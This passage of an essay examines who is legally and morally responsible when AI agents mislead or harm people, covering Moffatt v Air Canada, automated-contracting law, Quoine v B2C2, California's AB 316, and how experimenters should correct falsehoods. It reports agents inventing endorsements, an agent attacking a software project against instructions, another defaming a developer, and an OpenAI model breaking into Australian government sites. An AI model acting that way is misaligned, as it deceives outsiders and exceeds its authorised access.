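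Vicarious liability doesn't strictly apply either. It makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a removal man carelessly drops a customer's piano, his firm has to pay for it, however well it trained him. But the employer is liable only if the employee committed a wrong. Software can't be negligent in law, so an AI agent that sends a false email has committed no wrong for Ines's university to answer for.

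The university can still be liable for a wrong of its own, such as letting the agent write to people without anyone checking its messages. A court can also treat the email as the university's own statement, made through a machine.

### The airline and its chatbot

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took this approach in the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the lower fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the page it linked to had the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept such requests after travel.

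Moffatt also phoned the airline, learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (in Canadian dollars), and bought two tickets at full price. Moffatt applied for a refund within a week, but Air Canada wouldn't pay. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline says it offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The argument would have been weak even if the information had come from a human in a call centre, since companies are routinely held responsible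 for what their staff tell customers.

Rivers replied that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It owed its customer a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

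He awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what he thought Moffatt had paid and what the trip would have cost at the reduced fare. Interest of $36.14 and $125 in tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (He seems to have added up the two tickets $10 short, so Moffatt should probably have received slightly more.)

In an email to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, sent five days after the ruling, Steve Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. That seems fair, since Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers found the airline careless in a single sentence. An airline that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won.

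The reasoning about the website extends easily to an email account that a university sets up for its agent. The Munich court that ruled against Google in 2026 likewise treated an AI summary as Google's own statement. The duty of care is harder to extend, because Moffatt was a customer asking a company about its own prices, while a charity worker who receives an unexpected email from an agent isn't buying anything from the people who run it.

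### Contracts that no person has read

Contract law poses more risk to a careful experimenter, because a promise can bind someone who wasn't careless. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model statute from 1999, rejects the argument that a deal isn't binding because no human agreed to it. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a blog post by the law firm Proskauer, reports that every state except New York has adopted the Act.

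Section 14 of the Act covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Minnesota's version, published by the Revisor of Statutes as *Automated Transactions*, lets two such programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program and a person can also form a contract, for instance when the person clicks a button she knows will complete a sale. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

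The Act's drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results. They were mostly thinking of programs that can only follow preset rules, like an online bookshop's ordering system. But they also foresaw programs that would learn and rewrite their own instructions, and expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if such programs appeared.

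In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no legal force until a country enacts it. It expressly covers systems that can produce different outputs from the same input, as language models usually can. Under Article 7, the parties can agree to whom the system's actions are attributed. If they haven't, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", who can't disown it merely because the outcome was unexpected.

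Several people may seem to be using an agent at once. In its guide to the Model Law, UNCITRAL (2025) suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited from the action. For the AI Village, these factors all point to Sage rather than Anthropic. An action can be attributed to the user even if the user doesn't know what the system is doing. Attribution doesn't settle liability, which depends on other law, and the user can still pursue a supplier whose product was faulty.

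Businesses that deal with one another regularly could settle these questions in writing. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved their May 2026 draft. Such terms won't help an outsider whom an agent contacts unexpectedly and who hasn't agreed to them.

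Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries may leave out, makes an exception for some unexpected actions. The other party can't rely on an action if two conditions hold:

- The person running the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that this person didn't expect it.

Suppose a customer tried to use these rules to enforce the promise one of Andon Labs' vending agents made to sell a Cybertruck for a dollar. The second condition clearly holds, because anyone would know that the lab didn't expect to sell trucks for a dollar. The first is more doubtful. Andon Labs was running its agents to find out how they fail, and users kept trying to trick them, so a lawyer could argue that the lab should have expected absurd discounts. An experimenter who knows her agent's weaknesses therefore gets less protection from Article 8 than one who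 knows nothing about them. She would probably have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which Article 8 leaves in place. Under that law, a buyer generally can't enforce a price that he knows is a mistake.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The law of mistake depends on what each side knew, which makes it hard to apply when both sides have left the deal to computers overnight. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

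Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which a firm called B2C2 traded. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. Over several days, the orders on its own exchange dwindled. Quoine's system then flagged two customers who might be unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price available.

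That price came from B2C2. Its software had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it could keep working if the market was empty. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because its customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 either knew this or should have known. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, because the software could do only what he had programmed it to do. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written nearly all of the software. The judges asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his fallback price,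 and whether he was trying to exploit such mistakes. They accepted that his main aim had been to protect his firm if something unexpected happened, so B2C2 won.

The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. On that view, Quoine's main argument would have failed whatever Boonen knew.

The court considered what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. If he had learned of the fault an hour before the trades and left the software running to profit from it, this would have counted against B2C2. The same would apply to an experimenter who reads her agent's logs, sees it exploiting someone's mistake, and lets it continue.

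One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought the court should approach the case on the basis that any human would have seen that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

The majority relied on the software being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers how Singapore's law of mistake should treat systems that don't work this way. Suppose a hall owner means to charge $300 but types $30. Ines's agent notes in its reasoning that this must be a typing error, and accepts at once. Ines hasn't read the exchange, and the engineers who trained the model have never heard of the hall. If a court looks only for a human who knew of the mistake, the owner has to accept $30, although he could have escaped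 the contract if Ines's human assistant, Tom, had written the same note. It would be fairer to adopt Mance's starting point and ask what any human would have noticed, because otherwise experimenters could profit from not reading their logs.

### A delivery that the shop cannot make

Suppose Ines's agent runs a gift shop for her university in Minnesota. Ms Lund orders 40 printed mugs for a reunion on Saturday. The agent promises to deliver them by Friday for $400, and she pays. The agent never checked how long the printer needs, which is three weeks.

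The shop and Ms Lund almost certainly have a contract. Courts go by what the parties' words and actions conveyed, and the shop offered 40 mugs by a certain date at a price Ms Lund accepted. Under section 14, it makes no difference that no human at the shop saw the order.

The contract binds the university, because the shop trades in its name. The agent can't be a party to a contract, and the model developer promised Ms Lund nothing. Ines isn't personally bound, just as a supermarket manager isn't personally bound by the supermarket's contracts. An experimenter who opened a shop without a company or university behind it would be personally bound.

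If Ms Lund buys similar mugs elsewhere for $520, the university would ordinarily owe her a $400 refund plus the extra $120. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, as Moffatt had to, or that anyone knew the promise was false, as she would for fraud. The university can't excuse itself by saying nobody could have printed the mugs in time, because it took that risk when it promised a date.

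She may well have known that the shop was an experiment, but even a sign like Andon Market's, announcing that an AI runs the shop, wouldn't cancel her contract. She paid real money for real mugs, and customers of any new business know that it may make mistakes. Her knowledge would matter more if it concerned the promise itself. If she knew from earlier orders with the same printer that the work always took three weeks, the university could argue that she must have realised the date was a mistake. A court would be unlikely to enforce a promise that she had talked the agent into as a joke, because she couldn't reasonably have taken it seriously.

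The university could avoid much of this by stating on the order page, before customers pay, that no order is final until a person confirms it. The agent's message would then be provisional, and Tom could look up the printing time in a minute. A notice saying "this shop is an experiment" would help little more than a general warning at the bottom of an email.

An agent can't bind an organisation it has no connection with. When the agent told a baker that the town council would pay for 200 rolls, this created no contract with the council, because the council had done nothing to suggest that the agent could speak for it. The baker would have to claim against the university that ran the agent.

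### Testing the employee analogy

Courts may compare an AI agent to an employee because the comparison is familiar, even though the agent isn't one. The comparison works differently for harms than for promises.

An employer has to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes within the scope of employment, which roughly means while doing the job. An employee who disobeys orders is usually still within that scope. If a courier speeds against his firm's instructions and hits a cyclist, the firm has to pay, because he was still delivering parcels. The firm probably wouldn't have to pay if he hit the cyclist while using the van at the weekend to help his brother move house.

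When Järviniemi and colleagues reran AISI's hacking incident, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked the software project despite an instruction in capital letters not to. Like the speeding courier, it was still trying to complete its task, so by that analogy the experimenter would be liable despite having given the right instruction.

MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh is harder to classify. A human programmer who published a rant about someone who had rejected his code might be pursuing a private grudge, which could take him outside the scope of his employment. But MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to blog about its work, and an agent has no private life, so nearly everything it does would fall within its job. The analogy with employment therefore comes close to making operators strictly liable for the harms their agents cause.

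Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal is bound by a promise made on her behalf if she led an outsider to reasonably believe that whoever made it could act for her, even if she had privately forbidden it. Suppose Ines forbids the gift-shop agent to give discounts, and it gives Ms Lund 10% off. The university has to honour the discount, because it put the agent in charge of sales and Ms Lund couldn't have known about the ban. If the agent offered 99% off, Ms Lund ought to wonder whether it was allowed to.

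Apparent authority wouldn't have applied to the fake identities in AISI's test. The maintainer didn't know a government institute was behind them, so he couldn't have relied on its authority.

There is much less reason to excuse an experimenter for what her AI agent does than to excuse someone who hires an independent contractor. Someone who hires a builder usually isn't liable for the builder's carelessness, because the builder decides how to do the work. An experimenter could argue that the same rule should protect her, since an open-ended agent also chooses its own steps. But a neighbour whose wall the builder knocks down can sue the builder, who has money or insurance, while a person misled by an AI agent can't sue the agent. If courts accepted the experimenter's argument, experimenters could also reduce their liability by giving their agents more freedom.

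### Agency law as a guide to design

Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify what can go wrong between a person and her AI agent, including problems of information asymmetry, discretionary authority and loyalty. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this literature, explains that it is hard to determine what an agent knows or ought to know, and how much discretion its principal has given it. The agent may also fail to act in the principal's best interest.

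Some of the documented cases fit this description well. Andon Labs' staff couldn't tell from a vending agent's answers that its script for filling Amazon carts didn't exist, and nobody could say whether the instruction to "do random acts of kindness" authorised an agent to email Rob Pike. But an agent's loyalty to its principal does little to protect outsiders, because a loyal agent may lie to a supplier to get its principal a lower price.

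Kolt doubts that the usual ways of keeping human agents honest, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work for AI agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale. His doubt, like Matthias's about supervision, is more convincing for software that makes thousands of trades an hour than for an agent that sends a few emails a day.

Other legal scholars also prefer to borrow from agency law rather than apply it directly. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) uses it to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, for example by preventing agents from exceeding their authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes using lessons from agency law to train models to behave as people intend, but doesn't advocate legal personhood for agents.

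*Towards Agentic AI Governance* also describes a bolder proposal, to amend agency law so that it recognises computer programs as agents. A court would identify the principal from who was involved, who supervised the program and who could control it directly. This might help a victim when several companies each claim that another was in charge, but it could give experimenters a new defence. At present, a university can't easily say that a tool it used exceeded its authority. If the gift-shop agent were an agent in law, the university could argue that the agent had no authority to promise Friday delivery and that Ms Lund should have realised this.

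According to the review, most of this work relies on the common law, the tradition of England and its former colonies, and neglects civil-law countries such as France and Germany. The UNCITRAL Model Law is more useful in those countries because it is meant to work in any country and to leave existing agency law in place.

### What California's AB 316 leaves open

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system alleged to have caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). This rule has applied since 1 January 2026. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) explains that the bill that introduced it, AB 316, was a response to dangers such as AI coaxing children into self-harm.

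The bill creates no new liability, so a victim still needs an ordinary claim, usually under the state's general rule that people must pay for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. Amendments in September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on certain defences and evidence (California Legislature, 2025). The table applies the final text to arguments an experimenter might make in a negligence case.

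| Argument | Position under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent did it by itself | Barred |
| The harm would have happened anyway | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The developer or testing firm was also at fault | Allowed, as evidence of another party's comparative fault |
| The victim was careless too | Allowed, as evidence of comparative fault |
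| The victim sued too late | Allowed, as another affirmative defence (one that can defeat a claim even if the victim proves everything else) |
| I took reasonable care | Not affected, because the victim has to prove carelessness |

Comparative fault divides responsibility by percentages. The law allows evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", which probably excludes the agent. Ines could therefore ask a jury to put 30% of the blame on the model developer, but probably not on the model itself.

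"The agent did it by itself" and "nobody could have foreseen it" may describe the same event. Suppose the incident in which Ines's agent told a caretaker to leave a gate open had happened in California, and he sued her for his stolen bicycle. AB 316 would stop her from arguing that the agent had invented the fire brigade's order on its own. But she could still argue that, after months of testing, nobody would have expected it to invent one, and a jury might well agree. To convince the jury, she would have to show what she had tested, what she had read and what she knew about her agent.

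## What is owed to people who were misled

If a California jury accepts that nobody would have expected Ines's agent to invent an order from the fire brigade, the caretaker loses his case and does not get his bicycle back. Ines may still owe him something, even if he can't claim it in court. Many of the people agents mislead, such as a charity worker who loses an afternoon, would never go to court.

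### Regret without fault

In his essay *Moral Luck*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any onlooker because he was the one driving. Other people will try to console him, but they would think less of him if he got over it too easily. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret, and it often comes with a wish to make amends.

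Agent-regret explains why Ines shouldn't be indifferent to the theft, but it doesn't prove that she owes the caretaker a bicycle. Someone can accept everything Williams wrote and still think that making up for a harm that wasn't your fault is generosity rather than a duty. On this view, because Ines took every reasonable precaution, the theft was the caretaker's bad luck, and she has no more duty to pay for it than his neighbours have. He should thank her if she buys him a bicycle, but he has no grounds for complaint if she doesn't.

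That is true of some accidents. When two careful drivers slide into each other on unexpected ice, each has exposed the other to the same risk, so it seems fair for each to bear their own loss. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that victims have a claim when someone exposes them to a greater risk than they impose in return. The caretaker was not running an agent that might ring Ines with invented orders, so by Fletcher's test Ines owes the caretaker for the bicycle. The argument would be weaker if village halls ran unreliable agents of their own.

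The generosity view also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Once Ines knows that her agent has told someone a falsehood, leaving it uncorrected is a new choice, and she can be at fault for that even if the original falsehood wasn't her fault. Returning any money she gained from the falsehood isn't an act of generosity either.

### Undoing the bargain

Under existing law, someone led into a contract by a false statement can usually undo it and get his money back, even if the other party honestly believed the statement. In the English case *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), an ageing solicitor overstated his practice's earnings while persuading a younger one to join it and buy his house. The buyer found out and refused to complete the purchase. The Court of Appeal released him and gave him back his deposit, though he hadn't properly alleged that the seller knew the figures were wrong. Sir George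 Jessel, one of the judges, reasoned that nobody should keep a benefit from a statement he now admits is false. American law also lets people undo a contract because of an innocent misstatement if it was important to the deal and they were justified in relying on it.

This is probably the best option for Mr Reyes, the gym owner who paid $500 because an agent invented a charity's endorsement. He doesn't have to show that Ines knew about the claim or was careless. He gives up his place on the leaflets and gets his $500 back. He could lose this right if he carried on with the deal after learning the truth, or if he waited too long.

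Undoing the bargain doesn't cover everything Mr Reyes might lose. In *Whittington v Seale-Hayne* (1900), poultry breeders rented a farm after the landlord innocently assured them that it was sanitary. The water was bad, the manager fell ill and the birds died. The breeders recovered their rent and the cost of repairs they had been obliged to make, but not the value of the birds. If Mr Reyes had spent another $200 on posters advertising his gym's link with the course, he would need a different claim to recover it. The generosity view is most plausible for these losses, because Ines gained nothing from the posters.

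A charity worker who spent an afternoon dealing with a false email made no agreement that could be undone. But if she replied and her reply is now part of the experiment's data, the experimenter has gained something from her and can offer to delete the reply.

### Five forms of repair

| Form of repair | When it is due | Does it depend on blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the falsehood | As soon as the experimenter learns of it | No |
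| Telling the person | As soon as she knows whom the agent misled and roughly what was false | No |
| Correcting it wherever it spread | When other people might act on it, or it misrepresents someone it names | No |
| Returning money or time | Always, for money the falsehood brought in; for other losses, when the falsehood caused them and the risk was one-sided | Not for money gained; for other losses, blame makes the claim stronger |
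| Apologising | When the falsehood cost someone something, or treated someone badly | Blame affects what she should admit |

The experimenter first has to stop the agent from emailing the false claim, because correcting earlier emails does little good while it is still sending new ones. The experimenter also has to remove the claim from the agents' notes. As long as the phrase "social proof" stayed in the Village agents' notes, any of them could have started using it again.

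An experimenter can pay for the time that misled people lost. If a charity worker's time costs her employer $25 an hour and she lost four hours, a payment of $100 to the charity would be about right. The experimenter should offer the money without waiting to be asked, since few people would bill a stranger for lost time.

Correcting a falsehood may mean removing it. After its agents' unsanctioned activity in July, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had interacted with. It also contacted other affected parties. Shambaugh asked MJ Rathbun's operator to switch the agent off, but he asked GitHub to keep its account as a public record. Malicious code should be removed once somebody has saved a copy, because it can still harm people, but a post that attacks someone can stay up with a correction at the top if that person prefers.

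### Debriefing after a deception nobody planned

Psychologists sometimes mislead study participants on purpose, and they have rules for putting this right. Standard 8.08 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code requires them to give participants a prompt opportunity to learn what the study was about, and to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know of. They may delay this for scientific or humane reasons if they take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm. If they learn that their procedures have harmed a participant, they must take reasonable steps to minimise the harm, whether or not anyone was careless. Standard 8.07 also requires them to explain any deception by the end of data collection and to let participants withdraw their data.

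These rules assume that the researcher knows who took part and what she told them. An experimenter whose agent made something up may not know either until she reads the logs. An open-ended agent may also run for months, so her duty should begin when she discovers the falsehood rather than when the study ends.

The permission to delay shouldn't apply to unplanned falsehoods. Suppose Ines reads the email sent to Mr Reyes and says nothing for a week because she is curious whether he will ring the charity. She is now deceiving him deliberately, and she needs the same justification and ethical review as a psychologist who planned to deceive him.

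A debriefing also has to do more than say that the information was false. In 1975 Lee Ross and colleagues gave students invented scores for how well they could tell real suicide notes from fake ones. After the researchers revealed that the scores were made up, students who had been given high scores still rated their ability higher than those given low scores. A fuller debriefing, which explained how first impressions can survive a correction, removed most of the effect. A charity that receives only "please ignore our last email" may therefore still partly believe the endorsement.

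Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-written comments to try to change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a discussion forum on Reddit. They had planned the deception and knew where they had posted it, so they had none of the practical difficulties that follow an unplanned one. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that their accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. The researchers reviewed every comment before posting it. BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors* reports that they approached the forum's moderators only after the study, to start a "debrief".

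The moderators ended up doing much of the debriefing. They published a long notice, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, telling users that they had a right to know about the experiment and whom to contact. They also asked for an apology from the researchers, who apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but added that the subject was important enough to justify it. Researchers can regret the harm a study did and still think it was worth doing. But this apology was for breaking a rule, and the people who had sympathised with an invented rape victim had the more serious complaint that they had been deceived.

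The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It said at first that it had no power to block publication, and that doing so would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the findings important. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers then decided not to publish. The moderators had asked for this, and it is the closest equivalent to letting a whole forum withdraw its data. But it did not correct what individual users believed, and it prevented other people from learning whatever they could have from the study.

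### How soon to tell people

OpenAI's agents broke into Australian government websites. This is a different wrong from telling falsehoods, but it creates the same duty to tell the victims what happened, because the company knew something important that they didn't.

An unreleased OpenAI model had the task of researching spending on medicines. It found its way into non-public parts of a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament:

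| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model gets into the Medicare statistics site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the site offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

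OpenAI therefore waited at least 29 days between recording the breach and reporting it. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) mentions new Australian laws that give firms 72 hours to disclose an intrusion. The government may introduce a similar rule for AI companies whose products cause one.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company's response was "not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him explaining that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The company deserves some credit for sending it, but this also means that while OpenAI waited,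 the agency had no chance to fix a weakness that someone else could have used.

The notice was still inaccurate after the wait. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. The company later said the model had retrieved credentials, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). A short email on 13 August, marked as provisional, would have served the agency better.

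Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, also called the way OpenAI had notified the government "unacceptable", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. How experimenters deliver a correction matters too, though on a smaller scale. If the false email went to a charity's general inbox and a named employee answered it, the correction should go to that employee as well.

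Since then OpenAI has apologised at length, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and through Kwon. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company committed funding to improve cyber defences and set up a local response task force. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and Kwon promised the inquiry that it would now notify those affected immediately. He also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. That is probably sound advice, but following it would mean that the victims share the cost of preventing a repeat of what OpenAI's model did.

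### What an apology should admit

MJ Rathbun's operator apologised to Scott Shambaugh without giving his name. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh called it half-hearted. The "if" is hard to defend, because the agent had attacked Shambaugh by name and he had already written publicly about the attack. Because the operator stayed anonymous, Shambaugh also had nobody to question or hold to a promise.

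An apology can honestly include an "if" when the experimenter doesn't know whether the falsehood caused any loss, but the "if" should apply only to the loss. A proper apology would be "Our agent told you something false, and we're sorry. If you lost time because of this, we'd like to pay you for it." In contrast, "we're sorry if our agent misled you" leaves the reader to work out whether it did.

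If a careful experimenter apologised for carelessness when correcting her agent's false statement, she would be making a false statement herself. Fear of legal consequences is often a poor reason to say nothing. In England and Wales, for instance, the Compensation Act 2006 provides that an apology doesn't by itself amount to an admission of negligence.

Sage's response to the Christmas emails focused mainly on stopping them. In the part of the reply that Willison quotes, Binksmith acknowledges that Pike had "a strong negative experience" but does not apologize. As for the false emails to charities and journalists, Tekofsky later added a line to her post saying that Sage had told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails. Neither she nor Binksmith mentions writing to the recipients or to Heifer International, though Sage may have done so privately. A charity worker who came across the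 post would learn that the endorsement was false, but she might dislike finding the email she had believed among a set of "hilarious" examples.

### Correcting forty emails

Suppose Sage had decided in November 2025 to correct these emails, and that 40 of the roughly 300 had arrived. It could have done so in six steps:

1. Pause outgoing mail and delete the false claims from every agent's notes.
2. Compare the agents' sent folders with the delivery-failure notices. The emails without a notice are the ones that probably arrived. The agents guessed many addresses, so one may have reached a stranger, who should get the correction too.
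3. Have a person read the 40 emails and mark what is false. At five minutes each, this takes three hours and 20 minutes. A language model can list the claims to check, but it shouldn't rely on the agents' notes to decide which are true.
4. Ring Heifer, which may already be getting questions about the tool. Ask whether the correction may mention that it declined. Its Senior Director should hear separately that an agent named her or him as a tester.
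5. Send each recipient one correction, however many false emails that person received.
6. Read the replies, pay for lost time where someone asks, and pass on the correction if a recipient has repeated the claim to anyone else.

With three minutes to send each correction and an hour for Heifer, the first round would take a little over six hours. The correction itself could be short:

> Last month an AI agent we run emailed you about a website that checks people's eligibility for benefits. The email said that Heifer International had validated the site. This is false. Heifer declined to be involved, and the agent misread its polite reply as approval. Nobody here checked the email before it went out, and we are sorry. If you told anyone else about Heifer's support, please forward them this message. If the email cost you time or money, you can ring me on the number below. Otherwise you don't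 need to reply.

The sentence about the misread reply gives the recipient a reason to drop the old belief, as the fuller debriefing did for Ross's students. The message doesn't link to the website, because a correction shouldn't advertise the product again. A journalist who received the emails about the puzzle game would need a different version, because nobody had misread a letter in that case. It would have to say that the agents made up the teachers and the player numbers.

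Some experimenters won't be able to work out who their agent reached, for example because it phoned people and kept no record. They can still publish a correction where those people are likely to look. For the benefits website, that would be the front page, since a charity considering the tool would go there before it found a blog post about AI agents.

### Whether to write again, and who should sign

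Each correction is one more unrequested message. If 40 people each spend a minute on it, it takes 40 minutes of their time, which is worthwhile if it saves even one of them an hour of looking into Heifer's endorsement. A correction is harder to justify for the agent's claim to have followed the Wanderbots channel "for years", because the host has nothing to undo unless he wrote back to thank the agent.

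The email Pike received contained no false claim to correct, and he had made it clear that he didn't want it. A private apology would have been another unwanted email from the same people. Replying in public, as Binksmith did, let Pike decide whether to read the reply. Telling a recipient not to reply isn't enough to make an email welcome. GPT-5.2 put "no reply needed" in the subject line of its thank-you note to The Carpentries, and somebody there still had to deal with it.

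An agent can write a better-worded apology than its operator. In a post preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, MJ Rathbun admits without any "if" that its attack was "personal and unfair" and promises to do better, but it doesn't name Shambaugh or retract any of the details it invented. Willison noted that the agent still appeared to be "running riot" across other projects afterwards. The operator could have made sure the agent kept its promise, by switching it off if necessary, but he had made no promise himself.

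Willison also wrote that thank-you notes from AI systems can't feel meaningful. The same is probably true of apologies, which matter partly because a person took the trouble to make them. An agent that writes its own correction may also add a new falsehood. It can safely send a customer a fixed notice that an order will be late, provided a person has confirmed the delay. Ines can also let her agent match the delivery failures and fill in the dates, but she should read every correction herself and send it under her own name.
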